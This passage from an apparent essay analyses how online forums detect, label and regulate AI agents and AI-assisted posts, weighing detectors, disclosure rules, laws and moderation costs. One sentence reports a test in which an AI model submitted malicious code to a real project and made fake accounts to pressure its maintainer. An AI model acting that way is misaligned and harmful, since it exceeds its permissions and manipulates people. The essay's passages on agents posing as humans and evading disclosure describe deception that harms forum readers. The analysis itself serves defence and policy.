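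LessWrong's moderators worry instead that a model may change what an author means. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* warns that models add qualifiers and swap words in ways authors overlook. A moderator explained in the comments that changing a few scattered sentences counts as light editing, but rewriting several in a row doesn't. Overlooked changes are a serious problem for second-language writers, because those who most need the help are the least able to check it. The installer may not notice that the model has turned "usually" into "always". But his own English might also distort his meaning, and limiting how much a model edits doesn't prevent that.

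LessWrong's policy, read literally, would require a translated answer to go entirely in a labelled block, since translation replaces every sentence. Wikipedia can be more lenient with translators because the original article is public, so an editor who reads both languages can compare the two and correct mistakes. Readers of a translated comment can make that comparison only if its author also posts the original.

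### Are human moderators fairer?

There is little evidence that people judge second-language writers more fairly than a good detector does. Stowe and colleagues also asked three experts to sort human essays from machine-written ones. The experts showed no significant bias against English learners, but they were right only 45% to 53% of the time, and people who are guessing will spread their mistakes fairly evenly. The samples were also small, with as few as 25 human essays per group for each expert, so only a large bias would have shown up.

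Who readers think wrote a text may also affect whether they suspect AI use. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed American participants human-written press releases under the names and photos of invented freelancers. Participants suspected AI use 42% of the time when the freelancer appeared to be East Asian and 35% when he appeared to be a White American. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for writing style, which they had deliberately varied. Longer and rarer words made participants more suspicious of both groups.

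Suspicion of AI use made participants less willing to hire any freelancer. They rated their willingness at about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text, and about 40 when they were sure it was AI. On a forum where people use invented names and no photos, readers mostly have only the prose to judge by.

*Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* describes an experiment in which reviewers judged research abstracts in non-standard English. The researchers found some evidence of bias, although they had deliberately made the English worse than most non-native scholars would write. In Russell and colleagues' study, the readers who were best at spotting machine text treated grammatical mistakes as a sign of a human author. Second-language writers may therefore seem less competent if they leave their mistakes in, but correcting them may make their writing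 more likely to be mistaken for machine text.

Unlike a text detector, moderators can consider evidence beyond the prose, but this helps a second-language writer only if they check that evidence before they act.

### Alternatives to removal

The installer could post in Polish. Readers could translate his answer with their browsers, and they would know that any odd phrasing came from the software, while his own words would stay on the page. But some readers would skip the comment, people searching in English might never find it, and moderators would also have to rely on a translation. He couldn't do this on r/opensource, which bans posts in languages other than English.

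Posting in another language doesn't avoid the detection problem either. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, reviewed 73 papers on detection and found no estimate of the false-positive rate that covered both formal and translated Russian prose. In Kirichenko's own tests on Russian text, removing the emphasis markers from a document changed a confident machine verdict to a human one, even though the words stayed the same.

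It would be better to post the translation with the original underneath. Most readers could follow the English, and anyone who knows Polish could check whether the model had changed the advice, which would answer LessWrong's concern about altered meaning. The original wouldn't prove that a person wrote the answer, because an agent can produce both versions.

A label would keep the answer on the page and show readers how a model had helped. It should be specific, such as "translated from Polish by a model", because "AI-generated" suggests there may be no human author. One LessWrong member proposed separate labels for text that a model had transcribed, edited or drafted. A moderator warned in the same discussion that a more detailed system would be harder for authors and readers to understand. People may also ignore anything with a label, and Neel Nanda said he expected to read a labelled block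 as probable slop. One extra label for translations would be simple enough to explain and would help the people with the least choice about using a model.

Finally, moderators can ask for a second piece of evidence before they penalise anyone. In The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), a lecturer named Hahn describes asking a student about a paper that Turnitin had flagged. The student immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings, which convinced Hahn that the software was wrong. Few people keep drafts of a forum comment, but someone who has just translated one will often still have the original. A moderator could also ask the installer how he ruled out the fan.

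This check works only if the rule allows translation. The installer's Polish draft would be good evidence that he wrote the answer himself, but on a forum that bans all AI-edited comments, it would also prove that he had broken the rule.

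## What can self-identification by agents achieve?

Rules that ask AI agents to identify themselves depend on honesty, just as a label such as "translated from Polish by a model" works only if the poster admits to using one. Such rules take a forum very little effort, and they rarely harm the lurkers, newcomers and second-language writers whom thresholds and detectors can shut out. But an operator who profits from passing an agent off as a person has good reason to ignore the rules. Their effect therefore depends largely on how the forum treats people who obey them.

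### Ways to identify an agent

The simplest form of self-identification is an account label, a word beside the username that marks everything the account posts. Labelling individual passages is more precise, because it can show that a model wrote only the third paragraph of a person's post. When operators register an agent, they give the site a contact who is responsible for it and describe what it is for, so moderators know whom to write to if a help-page bot posts its link forty times in one thread.

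None of this stops one operator from borrowing another's name. Software usually announces itself to a website in a line of plain text, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces that line with a signature:

1. The operator creates a private key and a public key, and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. Whenever the agent opens a page or submits a comment, its software signs the request with the private key. The signature covers details such as the forum's address and an expiry time, so a copy is useless on another forum or after that time.
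3. The forum fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.

The forum then knows which operator's software sent the comment, and can set one limit for all of that operator's agents or block them together. Unlike a personhood credential, which hides who its holder is, this kind of signature is meant to identify the operator. The European Commission (2026) suggests in its guidelines on AI transparency that agents could also identify themselves with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets.

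An unsigned comment proves nothing, because people don't sign their comments either. An operator who wants to hide can simply leave the signature out.

The last form is a model's own answer when someone asks whether it is an AI. This can work without the operator's help if the model's developer has trained it to answer truthfully.

### Reddit's [App] label

Reddit combines an account label with registration. Automated accounts that developers register get the label [App], and Biometric Update reports that Reddit will also apply it to "other non-violating automated accounts." An unregistered account may therefore get the label anyway if Reddit notices the automation. Social Media Today quotes Huffman's promise to readers, "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine," and reports that Reddit will restrict and possibly ban unlabeled bots that it detects.

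An account without the label may still be run by an agent. Suppose agents run 50 of a forum's 1,000 accounts, and 30 of them register. Agents then run 20 of the 970 unlabelled accounts, or about 2%, compared with 5% of all accounts before. That is an improvement, but the 20 unregistered agents are probably the ones with the most to hide, and they benefit if readers stop suspecting unlabelled accounts.

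An account run by a person can also get the label. PPC Land reports that a moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for repetitive chores could be labelled if the account shows signs of automation. Huffman acknowledged that such cases are a grey area. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* tells developers not to mix human and automated use in one account, so the moderator would need a second account for the script.

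The same policy restricts what a labelled account may do. It must have a clearly specified purpose and may visit only the subreddits it needs. It may not send private messages without the recipient's explicit consent, manipulate votes or karma, or post nearly identical text across subreddits. If an operator breaks these rules, Reddit can suspend the app and the operator's other accounts and web domains. For a marketer, having a domain blocked is much worse than losing a 26-cent account, because every link to the company's website stops working on Reddit.

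In a 2026 post clarifying its Rule 8, "Don't break the site," Reddit defined an "app" to include bots, AI agents and any other account that a person doesn't operate. Apps must identify themselves and register. Reddit also banned scripts and agents from creating accounts, though an operator may still post from a single automated account if it is labeled.

Reddit's ban on opening accounts by script is useful against Sybil attacks, and it barely restricts honest operators, who rarely need a hundred accounts. Reddit can remove a hundred accounts that a script opened without showing that a model wrote their comments or that any comment was false. It still needs evidence of how the accounts were opened, which ordinary moderators don't have.

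Reddit has a practical reason to permit bots, since a subreddit that banned them all would have to do their moderation work by hand. Moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and automated systems such as AutoModerator handled 68.6% of those removals, or about 56 million.

### Wikipedia approves the task

On the English Wikipedia, a bot operator has to apply for approval of a particular task, such as repairing dead links, and describe how the bot will do it. Other editors can object, and a group of experienced volunteers usually orders a short trial before deciding. An approved bot edits from its own account, which identifies the operator, and administrators can block the bot if it malfunctions.

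In return, operators can have an approved bot make many edits quickly, and a technical marker on its account lets editors hide its routine changes when they check recent edits for vandalism.

This system suits repetitive tasks better than conversation. If a bot repairs 50 links correctly in a trial, editors can reasonably expect it to repair the next 5,000. Fifty good answers about heat pumps are much weaker evidence of what an agent will write when someone asks about carbon monoxide, or when its operator changes its instructions. Volunteers also couldn't discuss every agent on a site as large as Reddit. But a small forum that gets three applications a year could copy the method and approve an agent for one narrow job rather than as a general member.

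### LessWrong's human co-author

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allows an agent to co-author a post or comment only if an existing human account is the primary author. That person must put substantial thought, effort and time into the content and vouch for the result. The rule dates from 2025, and the moderators left it unchanged when they revised the rest of the policy in March 2026.

Readers then have someone to question, which addresses much of the worry about testimony. The rule also limits volume. In 2025 LessWrong suggested that people who used AI for writing should spend at least one minute on every 50 words. At that rate a 1,000-word post takes 20 minutes. An agent could write 50 such posts a day, but its human partner would need almost 17 hours to vouch for them. Opening more accounts doesn't help an operator who follows the rule, because the limit is the human partner's time.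 An operator who ignores the rule can vouch for posts without reading them.

LessWrong lets an agent post without a human partner only if the agent has information that isn't widely known and a carefully considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This exception applies even if someone wants the information kept secret. Under the policy, it is more likely to apply if the agent is the only copy of its model, its abilities match or exceed what experts think AI can do, and its existence isn't public. LessWrong asks agents that are unsure whether they qualify to contact a moderator.

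Some readers wanted a wider exception, and one argued that agents should also be able to post for the benefit of animals or AI systems. Another replied that "humanity" already covers those cases, because many people care about animals and would be better off if animals suffered less. Moderators can't check what an agent believes, so they would have to judge whether the information is true and important. Still, the exception lets an agent publish a serious warning without posing as a person, which a complete ban wouldn't allow.

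An agent with access to a person's draft can also insert one of LessWrong's labelled blocks itself. Text drafted by a model must be labelled even if a person later edits it.

The label has to be easy to see. The blocks of model text use a different typeface, but one member commenting on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* at first thought that a model had written only the paragraph carrying its name. One moderator would have preferred the blocks to look like quotations, so that people skimming the post wouldn't mistake them for the author's words. Another had deliberately made them unobtrusive to show that authors were welcome to include a model's text. A label discreet enough to avoid embarrassing the author may fail to inform readers.

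### The EA Forum gives up on manual disclosure

The EA Forum first relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. It asked them to put a note at the top of a post if a model had written large parts of it. Authors who used a model only for research, feedback or correcting grammar didn't need a note. The moderators wanted readers to decide for themselves whether to read machine-written text. They also reduced the visibility of poor posts.

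Members argued about the note almost at once. One complained that the first line of an essay should interest the reader or convey its main point, and proposed moving the disclosure further down. A moderator answered that disclosure was for the reader's benefit, and that someone who learned only at the end that a model had written the post might have wasted a lot of time. The member replied that, as a reader, he was tired of opening new posts and finding a sentence about copy-editing. Another member suggested a colour code with an optional explanation, but the moderator worried that newcomers wouldn't understand it.

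The notes were unreliable in both directions. Some authors who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, wrote disclosures that the policy didn't require. One member thought the forum's warning box had scared them into disclosing. Other authors posted low-effort, generated text and used the required note to make it look more trustworthy, claiming that they had substantially edited and endorsed it.

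The moderators haven't published counts, but a hypothetical example shows the effect. Suppose models wrote most of the text in ten of 100 posts. Four of the ten authors say so in a note, and the other six add a note that understates the model's role. Another 20 authors disclose that a model checked their spelling. A reader who skips every post with a note avoids all ten but also misses 20 posts written by people, while one who skips only the four that fully disclose the model's role still opens the other six.

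While the manual rule was in force, moderators had used the detector Pangram to settle doubtful cases and found it very accurate. On 3 July 2026 they began letting it assign the labels. Each new post now gets one of three labels, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or no label. Moderators chose broad bands instead of exact scores so that they wouldn't depend on the detector being perfect. They also set the boundaries to miss some posts that contain a little AI writing, which protects authors but means readers aren't told about the AI writing in those posts.

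An author can see the label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This is fair to authors who would otherwise discover a mistaken label in public, but it also lets them revise until the label disappears. Anyone who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation.

Automatic labels remove the advantage that dishonest authors had under the manual system, since a false note no longer affects what readers see. They also spare everyone else from deciding whether spell-checking counts as AI use. But the EA Forum lost some information when it replaced self-identification with detection. The Polish installer could have written that a model translated his answer. Pangram can't detect this, so his translation gets the same "~Entirely AI Written" label as an essay generated from a one-sentence prompt. The labels also don't show whether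 an agent runs the account.

### When an honest label costs too much

LessWrong tells new members that a post consisting mostly of labelled blocks is "pretty unlikely" to get approved. A newcomer who follows the labelling rule can therefore expect a rejection, while one who hides the model's part only has to get past the detector and the moderators' suspicions. The forum has good reasons for wanting newcomers to write for themselves, but honest newcomers are the most likely to label their text, which makes them the easiest to reject.

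Established members face a milder version of the problem. Before the moderators assured him that his posts were fine, Neel Nanda wrote that if required to label them, he would have either ignored the rule or published on a personal blog instead of LessWrong and perhaps linked to it.

Contempt for labelled text can also reinforce itself. If readers expect labelled text to be slop, people who write well with AI will avoid the label or post elsewhere. The remaining labelled text gets worse on average, which gives readers more reason to skip it. One LessWrong member proposed having authors mark the passages they wrote themselves instead, which would feel less like a punishment. Honest authors might like that, but anyone posting generated text could use the mark too.

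A rough formula shows when disclosure pays:

value with a label > (1 − chance of detection) × value without a label − chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a marketer's agent posts a comment praising a heat pump. The comment is worth $1 to the marketer if readers think a human wrote it, and 10 cents if it is labelled as an agent's. Moderators catch one in five concealed comments. A caught comment earns nothing and leads to a ban, which costs the marketer 76 cents, the price given earlier for an account that has passed a karma threshold. A concealed comment is then worth about 65 cents on average, more than six times the value of a labelled one.

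To change the marketer's choice, the forum could raise the penalty above $3.50 or catch more than about half of the concealed comments. It could also make a labelled comment worth more than 65 cents, but this would not work for fake praise, which is valuable only because readers think a customer wrote it.

If an engineer values her ten-year-old account at $500, even a 1% chance of a ban costs her $5 on average, so she will probably disclose that a model fixed her grammar. The penalty deters her, though she does little harm, but hardly affects a marketer with disposable accounts.

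### Making disclosure worthwhile

A forum can reward disclosure by giving agents somewhere to post. It might show registered agents' answers in a separate tab, or collapsed beneath the human replies. The agent that correctly blamed the loose defrost sensor could then help without posing as a human heat pump owner. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives them a whole site. One LessWrong member suggested a more controlled version, in which the forum itself would run agents as named authors. These agents would earn karma and state whether they endorsed posts that their underlying models had helped to write.

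Forums could also reward registration with higher posting limits. A forum could allow an unregistered new account two comments a day and a registered agent twenty, as long as members can hide registered agents with one click. Wikipedia's approved bots already get a similar privilege. The extra comments take up readers' time, so the offer makes sense only for agents that do something members want.

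Finally, a forum can punish concealment without punishing disclosed use. If a member labels a chatbot's answer as such, moderators might let it stand or move it to the agents' tab. If the member denies using a chatbot and moderators find out, they suspend the member's account. This gives members a reason to be honest when they post. An amnesty for existing accounts would also help, because an operator who has concealed an agent for a year won't register it if doing so leads to a ban.

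Hacker News can't offer agents permission to post in exchange for identifying themselves, because its rule bans generated comments even when they are disclosed. That is a reasonable choice for a site that wants conversation between people, since a labeled comment still comes from a machine. But it gives honest operators nothing to gain by coming forward, so the site depends entirely on operators staying away or moderators catching them.

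These rewards would mostly attract operators of helpful agents and some people who use models openly. They would still help moderators deal with operators who don't identify their agents. Once honest operators have an easy way to comply, moderators can treat concealment as an offence in itself, without deciding whether the agent's advice was any good.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, explains that the EU postponed rules on high-risk AI but not Article 50. A grace period covered only the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, and only for systems already on the market. It ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

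The main duty falls on providers, the companies or people who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service. They must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's guidelines specifically include bots on social networks. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, no later than its first interaction with someone. It must also do so when a person asks about its nature or seems likely to be confused. A line in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark or a vague word like "assistant" is not enough.

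The word "agent" doesn't appear in the Act. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, pointed out that the draft guidelines went further than the Act by telling providers to make agents disclose that they are AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably foreseeable. The final version keeps that approach. The Commission offers the guidelines as practical guidance, and they can't change the Act.

Forums have few duties under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve labels and help people detect AI content, but a site that only hosts other people's posts isn't responsible for labelling them. The rule on interactive systems doesn't cover text that a person passes on, such as the answer the man pasted. Providers are exempt on this ground only if a person actually reviewed and sent the agent's messages, not merely if someone could have reviewed them.

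People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label what they publish. Professional users must label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone is legally responsible for publishing it and either a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance or an editor has had control over it. That exception could cover many company posts.

Systems that researchers develop and use solely for science are also exempt. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A team that wanted to run an experiment like the University of Zurich's might try to rely on this exemption, although research ethics and other laws would still apply.

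The Act is most likely to influence large AI companies, which sell products in Europe and could lose turnover. They can build disclosure into agents that millions of people use. An anonymous operator who assembles an agent from free components is much harder to find. The Commission exempts the makers of such components from Article 50 if what they release isn't a complete AI system, so the authorities may have no well-known company to approach.

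California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about what it says in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election, which doesn't include forum upvotes. An agent that invents a satisfied customer to sell heat pumps probably breaks this law, but one that hides its nature while giving free repair advice doesn't.

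California's bot law took effect in July 2019 and exempts online platforms, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). It defines a bot as an automated account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person." An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable, and on this point the law is well designed because it penalises only concealment.

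AB 410 would have gone much further. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would have required bots to disclose themselves before any interaction, answer truthfully when a person asked, and never try to mislead anyone about being a bot. The Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee held it back in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025). In September 2026 the governor signed a separate law on customer service chatbots. The official summary in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) still describes the general bot law as covering attempts to mislead people to encourage sales, among other things.

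The table applies these rules to the four replies in the heat-pump thread.

| Reply | Reddit's sitewide rules | EU duty to disclose an interactive AI | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled agent | Must register and carry a label | Provider must design it to disclose | Applies only to deception over a sale or an election |
| Man who pasted an answer | No duty | Not covered, because a person passed the text on | Probably not a bot |
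| Engineer who used a model for grammar | No duty | Not covered | Not a bot |
| Bot with a stock reply | Must register and carry a label | Not covered if it follows simple rules without AI | Applies only to deception over a sale or an election |

### Asking the model

A member who suspects that an account is run by an AI can ask it directly. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even if a business has given it another name and personality. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also asks them to be honest and transparent.

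Such rules are most useful in a private chat, where the model receives the question and the person sees its answer. On a forum, the operator's software may never pass the question on to the model, or it may discard an honest reply before posting. A model may also not realise that readers will think a real person wrote its words. If an operator asks for a comment in the voice of a retired heating engineer, the model may treat the request as fiction, which Anthropic's honesty rules allow. In the Zurich experiment, the prompt openly permitted invented personas. An operator can also choose a model whose developer has no such rules.

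Models don't always behave as their developers intend, either. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that in a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

Asking still does little harm, as long as moderators treat an admission differently from a denial. Suppose they privately question 100 suspicious accounts, 40 of which belong to agents. Half of the agents admit it, and all 60 people say they are human. Moderators can label or remove the 20 accounts that admitted it with little risk, apart from the occasional person who is joking. Of the 80 accounts that deny being an AI, 20 belong to agents. If the moderators banned everyone whose denial they didn't believe, they could ban up to 60 people to remove those 20 agents.

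## How should a forum combine people and classifiers?

Banning 60 people to remove 20 agents would do more harm than good on almost any forum, but most decisions are less clear-cut. Each forum has to choose how much to leave to software and how much to people. On 5 August 2026, Reddit proposed changing that balance. It said it wants communities to rely less on account-age and karma thresholds, which it called "invisible barriers" for new users, according to Social Media Today. It also gave more communities access to Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge posts against a community's own rules.

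### Rules Hub

AutoModerator mostly looks for particular words or patterns. To keep out advertising, the moderators of a heat-pump subreddit might have it hold every post that contains "discount code", but that would also hold a question from someone who suspects a discount code is a scam. With Rules Hub, moderators write the rule in ordinary language, and the model judges whether a post breaks the rule's intent. They choose which rules to enforce this way and whether the tool sends a suspect post to the review queue, hides it until a moderator approves it, or removes it. They can also test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and read logs that show why the system acted, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026).

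Reddit tested the tool for several months in more than 700 communities, fewer than one in a hundred of its total. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) puts that total at over 100,000. New communities got access in August, and Reddit planned a wider release later in the year. A new community has no working AutoModerator setup to lose, but it also has few old posts on which to test a rule.

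Rules Hub enforces forum rules in general rather than detecting agents specifically. It can stop an agent that advertises, because a rule against advertising applies to everyone and moderators don't have to show that a machine wrote the post. But the chatty account that blamed the defrost sensor would probably get through, since its answer was polite and on topic. If moderators wrote a rule against AI-generated comments, the model would have to classify each comment as written by a person or an AI. The small general-purpose models that *CrisisFake* tested were bad at that.

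Karma thresholds also block people who open new accounts to get around a ban, even if their first comments are good. Scott points out in *Reddit mods* that the barrier that stops these people also frustrates newcomers, and describes Reddit's plan as a bet that AI can tell the two groups apart. A model that reads only the comments can't do that when both groups write good ones.

### The moderators' reply

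One moderator replied on Reddit's forum for moderation news that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Scott reports that another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator yet, but said migration was still the goal. Reddit has also promised not to change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements and proved them with moderators, according to The Next Web. It says the tool isn't ready for larger or more complicated communities.

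The two-out-of-eight count comes from one subreddit, so it doesn't show how well Rules Hub works across Reddit. But the variety of rules makes the complaint believable. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities that account for more than 67% of Reddit's content. Huffman himself has called moderators' rules "sometimes strict and sometimes esoteric", 9to5Mac reported.

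In October, r/opensource adopted several rules that a model would struggle to enforce by reading a post. Besides banning AI, it now requires members to have "significant Reddit contributions" and an account at least a year old, Velasco reports. Reddit had called account age an invisible barrier two months earlier. A post doesn't show the age of its author's account, but AutoModerator can already check it. A project must also have its own community, which someone has to look up elsewhere.

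According to Reddit's transparency report for July to December 2025, moderators made only about 25 million of their 81 million removals by hand, or roughly 138,000 a day. AutoModerator and similar tools made the rest. Making those removals by hand would have taken moderators another 62,000 hours, even at the four seconds per item that one very fast moderator manages.

Community moderation and automation therefore partly overlap, because AutoModerator removes posts under rules that volunteers write. Moderators objected to losing a tool whose behaviour they control and can predict. Research by Shagun Jhaver, a doctoral student and Reddit moderator, found that AutoModerator saved time but left people to correct its mistakes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). The removal figures don't show how many of the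 81 million posts should have stayed up, or how many came from agents.

### A simple cost model

Forums differ in what a mistake costs them, so the same detector can suit one and harm another. A rough formula makes the comparison easier:

total harm = missed agent posts × harm per agent post + wrongly blocked human posts × harm per exclusion + reviews × moderator time

These three can only be added up in the same unit, so the example below measures each in minutes of somebody's time. All the numbers are invented. The detector catches 90% of agents' posts and wrongly flags 1% of people's posts, and a moderator needs five minutes to review each flag.

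On a small hobby forum, 60 readers might each waste five seconds on an agent's post, or five minutes in total. Blocking a person by mistake wastes the hour they spent writing a careful reply, and they may not come back.

On a large question-and-answer site, a bad answer can mislead visitors from search engines for years, so the harm from an agent's post counts as 30 minutes. The harm from blocking a person counts as only 20 minutes, since somebody else can often supply the same answer.

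In a support group, an agent that poses as a fellow patient does an hour's worth of harm, while blocking someone who has just asked for help does ten hours' worth. Time is a crude measure of this kind of harm, but the forum needs some way to weigh it against other harms.

| Per week | Hobby forum | Question-and-answer site | Support group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts by agents | 20 | 5,000 | 20 |
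| Harm if every post stays up | **100** | 150,000 | 1,200 |
| Harm if software removes every flagged post | 610 | **34,000** | 6,120 |
| Harm if moderators review every flagged post | 150 | 42,250 | **260** |

The hobby forum does best without the detector, the large site with automatic removal, and the support group with review. The hobby forum and the support group have the same number of posts, the same share of agents and the same detector, so their best choices differ only because the harms differ.

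For a forum choosing between removing flagged posts and leaving them up, removal does less harm when:

precision > harm per exclusion ÷ (harm per exclusion + harm per agent post)

The large site needs a precision above 40%, and its detector reaches 83%. The hobby forum needs 92% and the support group 91%, but both get only 64% because agents write a smaller share of their posts. A better detector could change the hobby forum's choice. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human posts, the forum would lose about 70 minutes a week with automatic removal, compared with 100 if it left everything up.

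#### When reviewers make mistakes

The table assumes that moderators always correct the detector's errors. If they misjudge one flagged post in ten, the support group's harm under review rises from 260 to 968 minutes. If they misjudge more than about 13%, the group would do better to leave every post up. People often misjudge text in experiments, so a support group shouldn't assume that review is safe just because a person does it.

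Moderators may also agree with the software without checking. The Next Web cites Wharton researchers who found that people accept AI outputs 80% of the time. If the support group's moderators confirmed 80% of flags, right or wrong, they would block eight people a week, and the total harm would exceed 5,200 minutes, more than four times the harm of doing nothing. The 80% figure doesn't come from a study of forum moderation, but the risk is a good reason to hide the classifier's score until the moderator has read the post and checked the account. In a support group, moderators should also leave a post up when they are unsure, because blocking a person does ten times as much harm as missing an agent.

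#### Two thresholds

The large site can do better than either removal or review alone by using both. Suppose 4,000 of its 5,450 weekly flags have very high scores, and people wrote only 40 of those posts. The site removes these automatically and has moderators review the other 1,450. Assuming again that the reviewers make no mistakes, total harm falls to about 23,000 minutes, from 34,000 with removal alone. Moderators would spend 121 hours a week on reviews. Reviewing every flag would take 454 hours, or about 90 volunteers working five hours each.

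The model leaves out some important harms. It counts posts but not votes, so it misses the effect of fake accounts on rankings. It also counts ten mistakes the same whether they affect ten people or one person whose style keeps triggering the detector. And it omits people who saw the barriers and never tried to post. A forum should try several values for each harm and see whether the best choice changes. If doubling the harm per exclusion reverses the result, its moderators don't know enough to automate removal.

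### What a high score should trigger

A forum can respond to a flagged account in ways other than removal and review. The table shows how six responses would affect two accounts the detector flagged in the heat-pump thread: the engineer, who used a model to tidy their grammar, and the chatty agent. It assumes the forum bans undeclared agents but lets people edit with a model.

| Response | Effect on the engineer | Effect on the agent |
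|---|---|---|
| Count its votes for less | She loses a little influence and doesn't notice | It can't promote a brand as easily |
| Lower its rate limit to two comments a day | None, if she posts once a week | It posts two comments instead of ten |
| Label the post | Readers may ignore good advice | Readers get a warning, but it keeps posting |
| Leave the post up and review it | None, if the moderator clears her | It keeps posting until a moderator acts |
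| Ask for proof of a human | A few seconds with a passkey, or her account if she can't or won't pass | Its operator can pass for a few cents |
| Remove the post | She loses the post and may leave | It loses the post and can try again |

A forum can use a hidden score to discount votes or sort a queue, but it should tell people when it hides what they wrote. When Reddit revokes a real person's vote by mistake, that person loses very little. But secretly hiding posts is cruel, because someone under a shadow ban may write for weeks to nobody and can't appeal a ban they don't know about.

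Lowering a suspicious account's rate limit is an underrated response. It hardly affects people who post rarely, and it reduces the damage the account can do while moderators gather evidence. It works badly in a support group, where a new member may need to reply many times in one evening. There, moderators could leave the account alone unless it starts sending links or private messages.

Automatic labels, like the EA Forum's, leave the decision to readers, but they don't help against fake votes. Asking for proof suits rules about who operates an account, but not a ban on generated text. Forums should also match their response to the kind of evidence they have. A high score from a text classifier on one short comment justifies a review at most. If a site's records show that one script opened forty accounts, the site can reasonably remove them all without judging their prose.

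#### Exempting people the forum already knows

Substack, a newsletter platform, combines automatic moderation with reputation. A newsletter's author writes rules for replies, and software hides certain replies. Substack exempts contributors, paid subscribers and accounts the author follows, but paid subscribers and followed accounts lose the exemption if the author has deleted their comments.

A karma threshold blocks newcomers until they have a reputation, whereas Substack lets them reply at once and uses reputation only to exempt people from the automatic check. A paying subscriber who has read for years without commenting is exempt from their first reply onward, so this is one of the few systems that give lurkers any credit. The drawback is that a marketer can buy a subscription too.

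A forum without subscriptions could exempt members from the text detector once a moderator has cleared them. If a moderator looks at the Polish installer's drafts and accepts that he writes his own answers, the detector could skip his comments for a year, so he wouldn't have to prove the same thing every week. The exemption should end early if the account's behaviour changes sharply, because its owner might have sold it or handed it to an agent.

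### Who should set the threshold?

Moderators should decide how readily software removes posts under their own community's rules, because they know best how much harm a mistake would do there. The support group and the question-and-answer site in the example need very different settings, so a single threshold for all of Reddit would serve at least one of them badly. Rules Hub gives moderators some of this control, since they choose the rules and the response. But Reddit runs the model, and a new version might apply the same rule differently. Moderators need notice of such changes and a chance to rerun their tests on old posts.

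The site's owner is better placed than volunteer moderators to set thresholds for accounts and votes, because only the owner can see sign-up records and links between accounts in different communities. A sitewide ban also affects every community, so one moderator team shouldn't be able to impose it.

Sites and their moderators both have reasons to misjudge how strict a filter should be. Reddit earns money from its audience, which has stopped growing. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reported that Reddit had 130.3 million daily users and that visits from search engines fell by more than a million a week in October. Lower barriers would help Reddit find new members, but volunteers would have to deal with any extra spam. Moderators are biased towards higher barriers, because they see every piece of spam that gets through and almost none of the people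 who give up. A sensible arrangement would let moderators choose the threshold and require the site to show them how many people that threshold blocks.

Moderators can only exercise that choice if they have an alternative to the site's own tools. Fortune (2026) suggests that Reddit's bigger challenge may be to preserve the balance of power that set it apart from other networks, including its reliance on volunteers to establish community rules. Yet Reddit is restricting outside software's access to its data and has put $1 million into helping developers move third-party tools onto its own developer platform. BotDefense closed after it lost access to the data it needed, so moderators have some reason to worry about depending on Reddit for both the data and the detection tools.

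### Appeals

A moderator who didn't make the original decision should hear each appeal, and shouldn't rely on the detector that produced the flag. A forum with three moderators can simply pass each appeal to the next person on a list. If the site's owner banned the account, the owner's staff have to hear the appeal, because volunteer moderators can't reverse a sitewide ban.

The notice should name the rule and the kind of evidence, so that the person has something to answer. The installer would at least know to send his Polish original if the notice read "Your comment resembled machine-written text", but not if it read "your post violated our guidelines". Meta has an outside Oversight Board that reviews some of its decisions. Following the board's guidance, Meta made its notices more specific for people whose content it removes after formal government reports, according to its *Integrity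 Reports, H1 2026*. A hobby forum doesn't need a board, but it could ask a trusted member who isn't a moderator to read a few rejected appeals each month.

More detailed notices also help operators learn what triggers a flag. A forum can limit what they learn by naming the type of evidence but not the score or exact threshold. A short notice is enough when one script opened the account along with dozens of others.

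### What to measure

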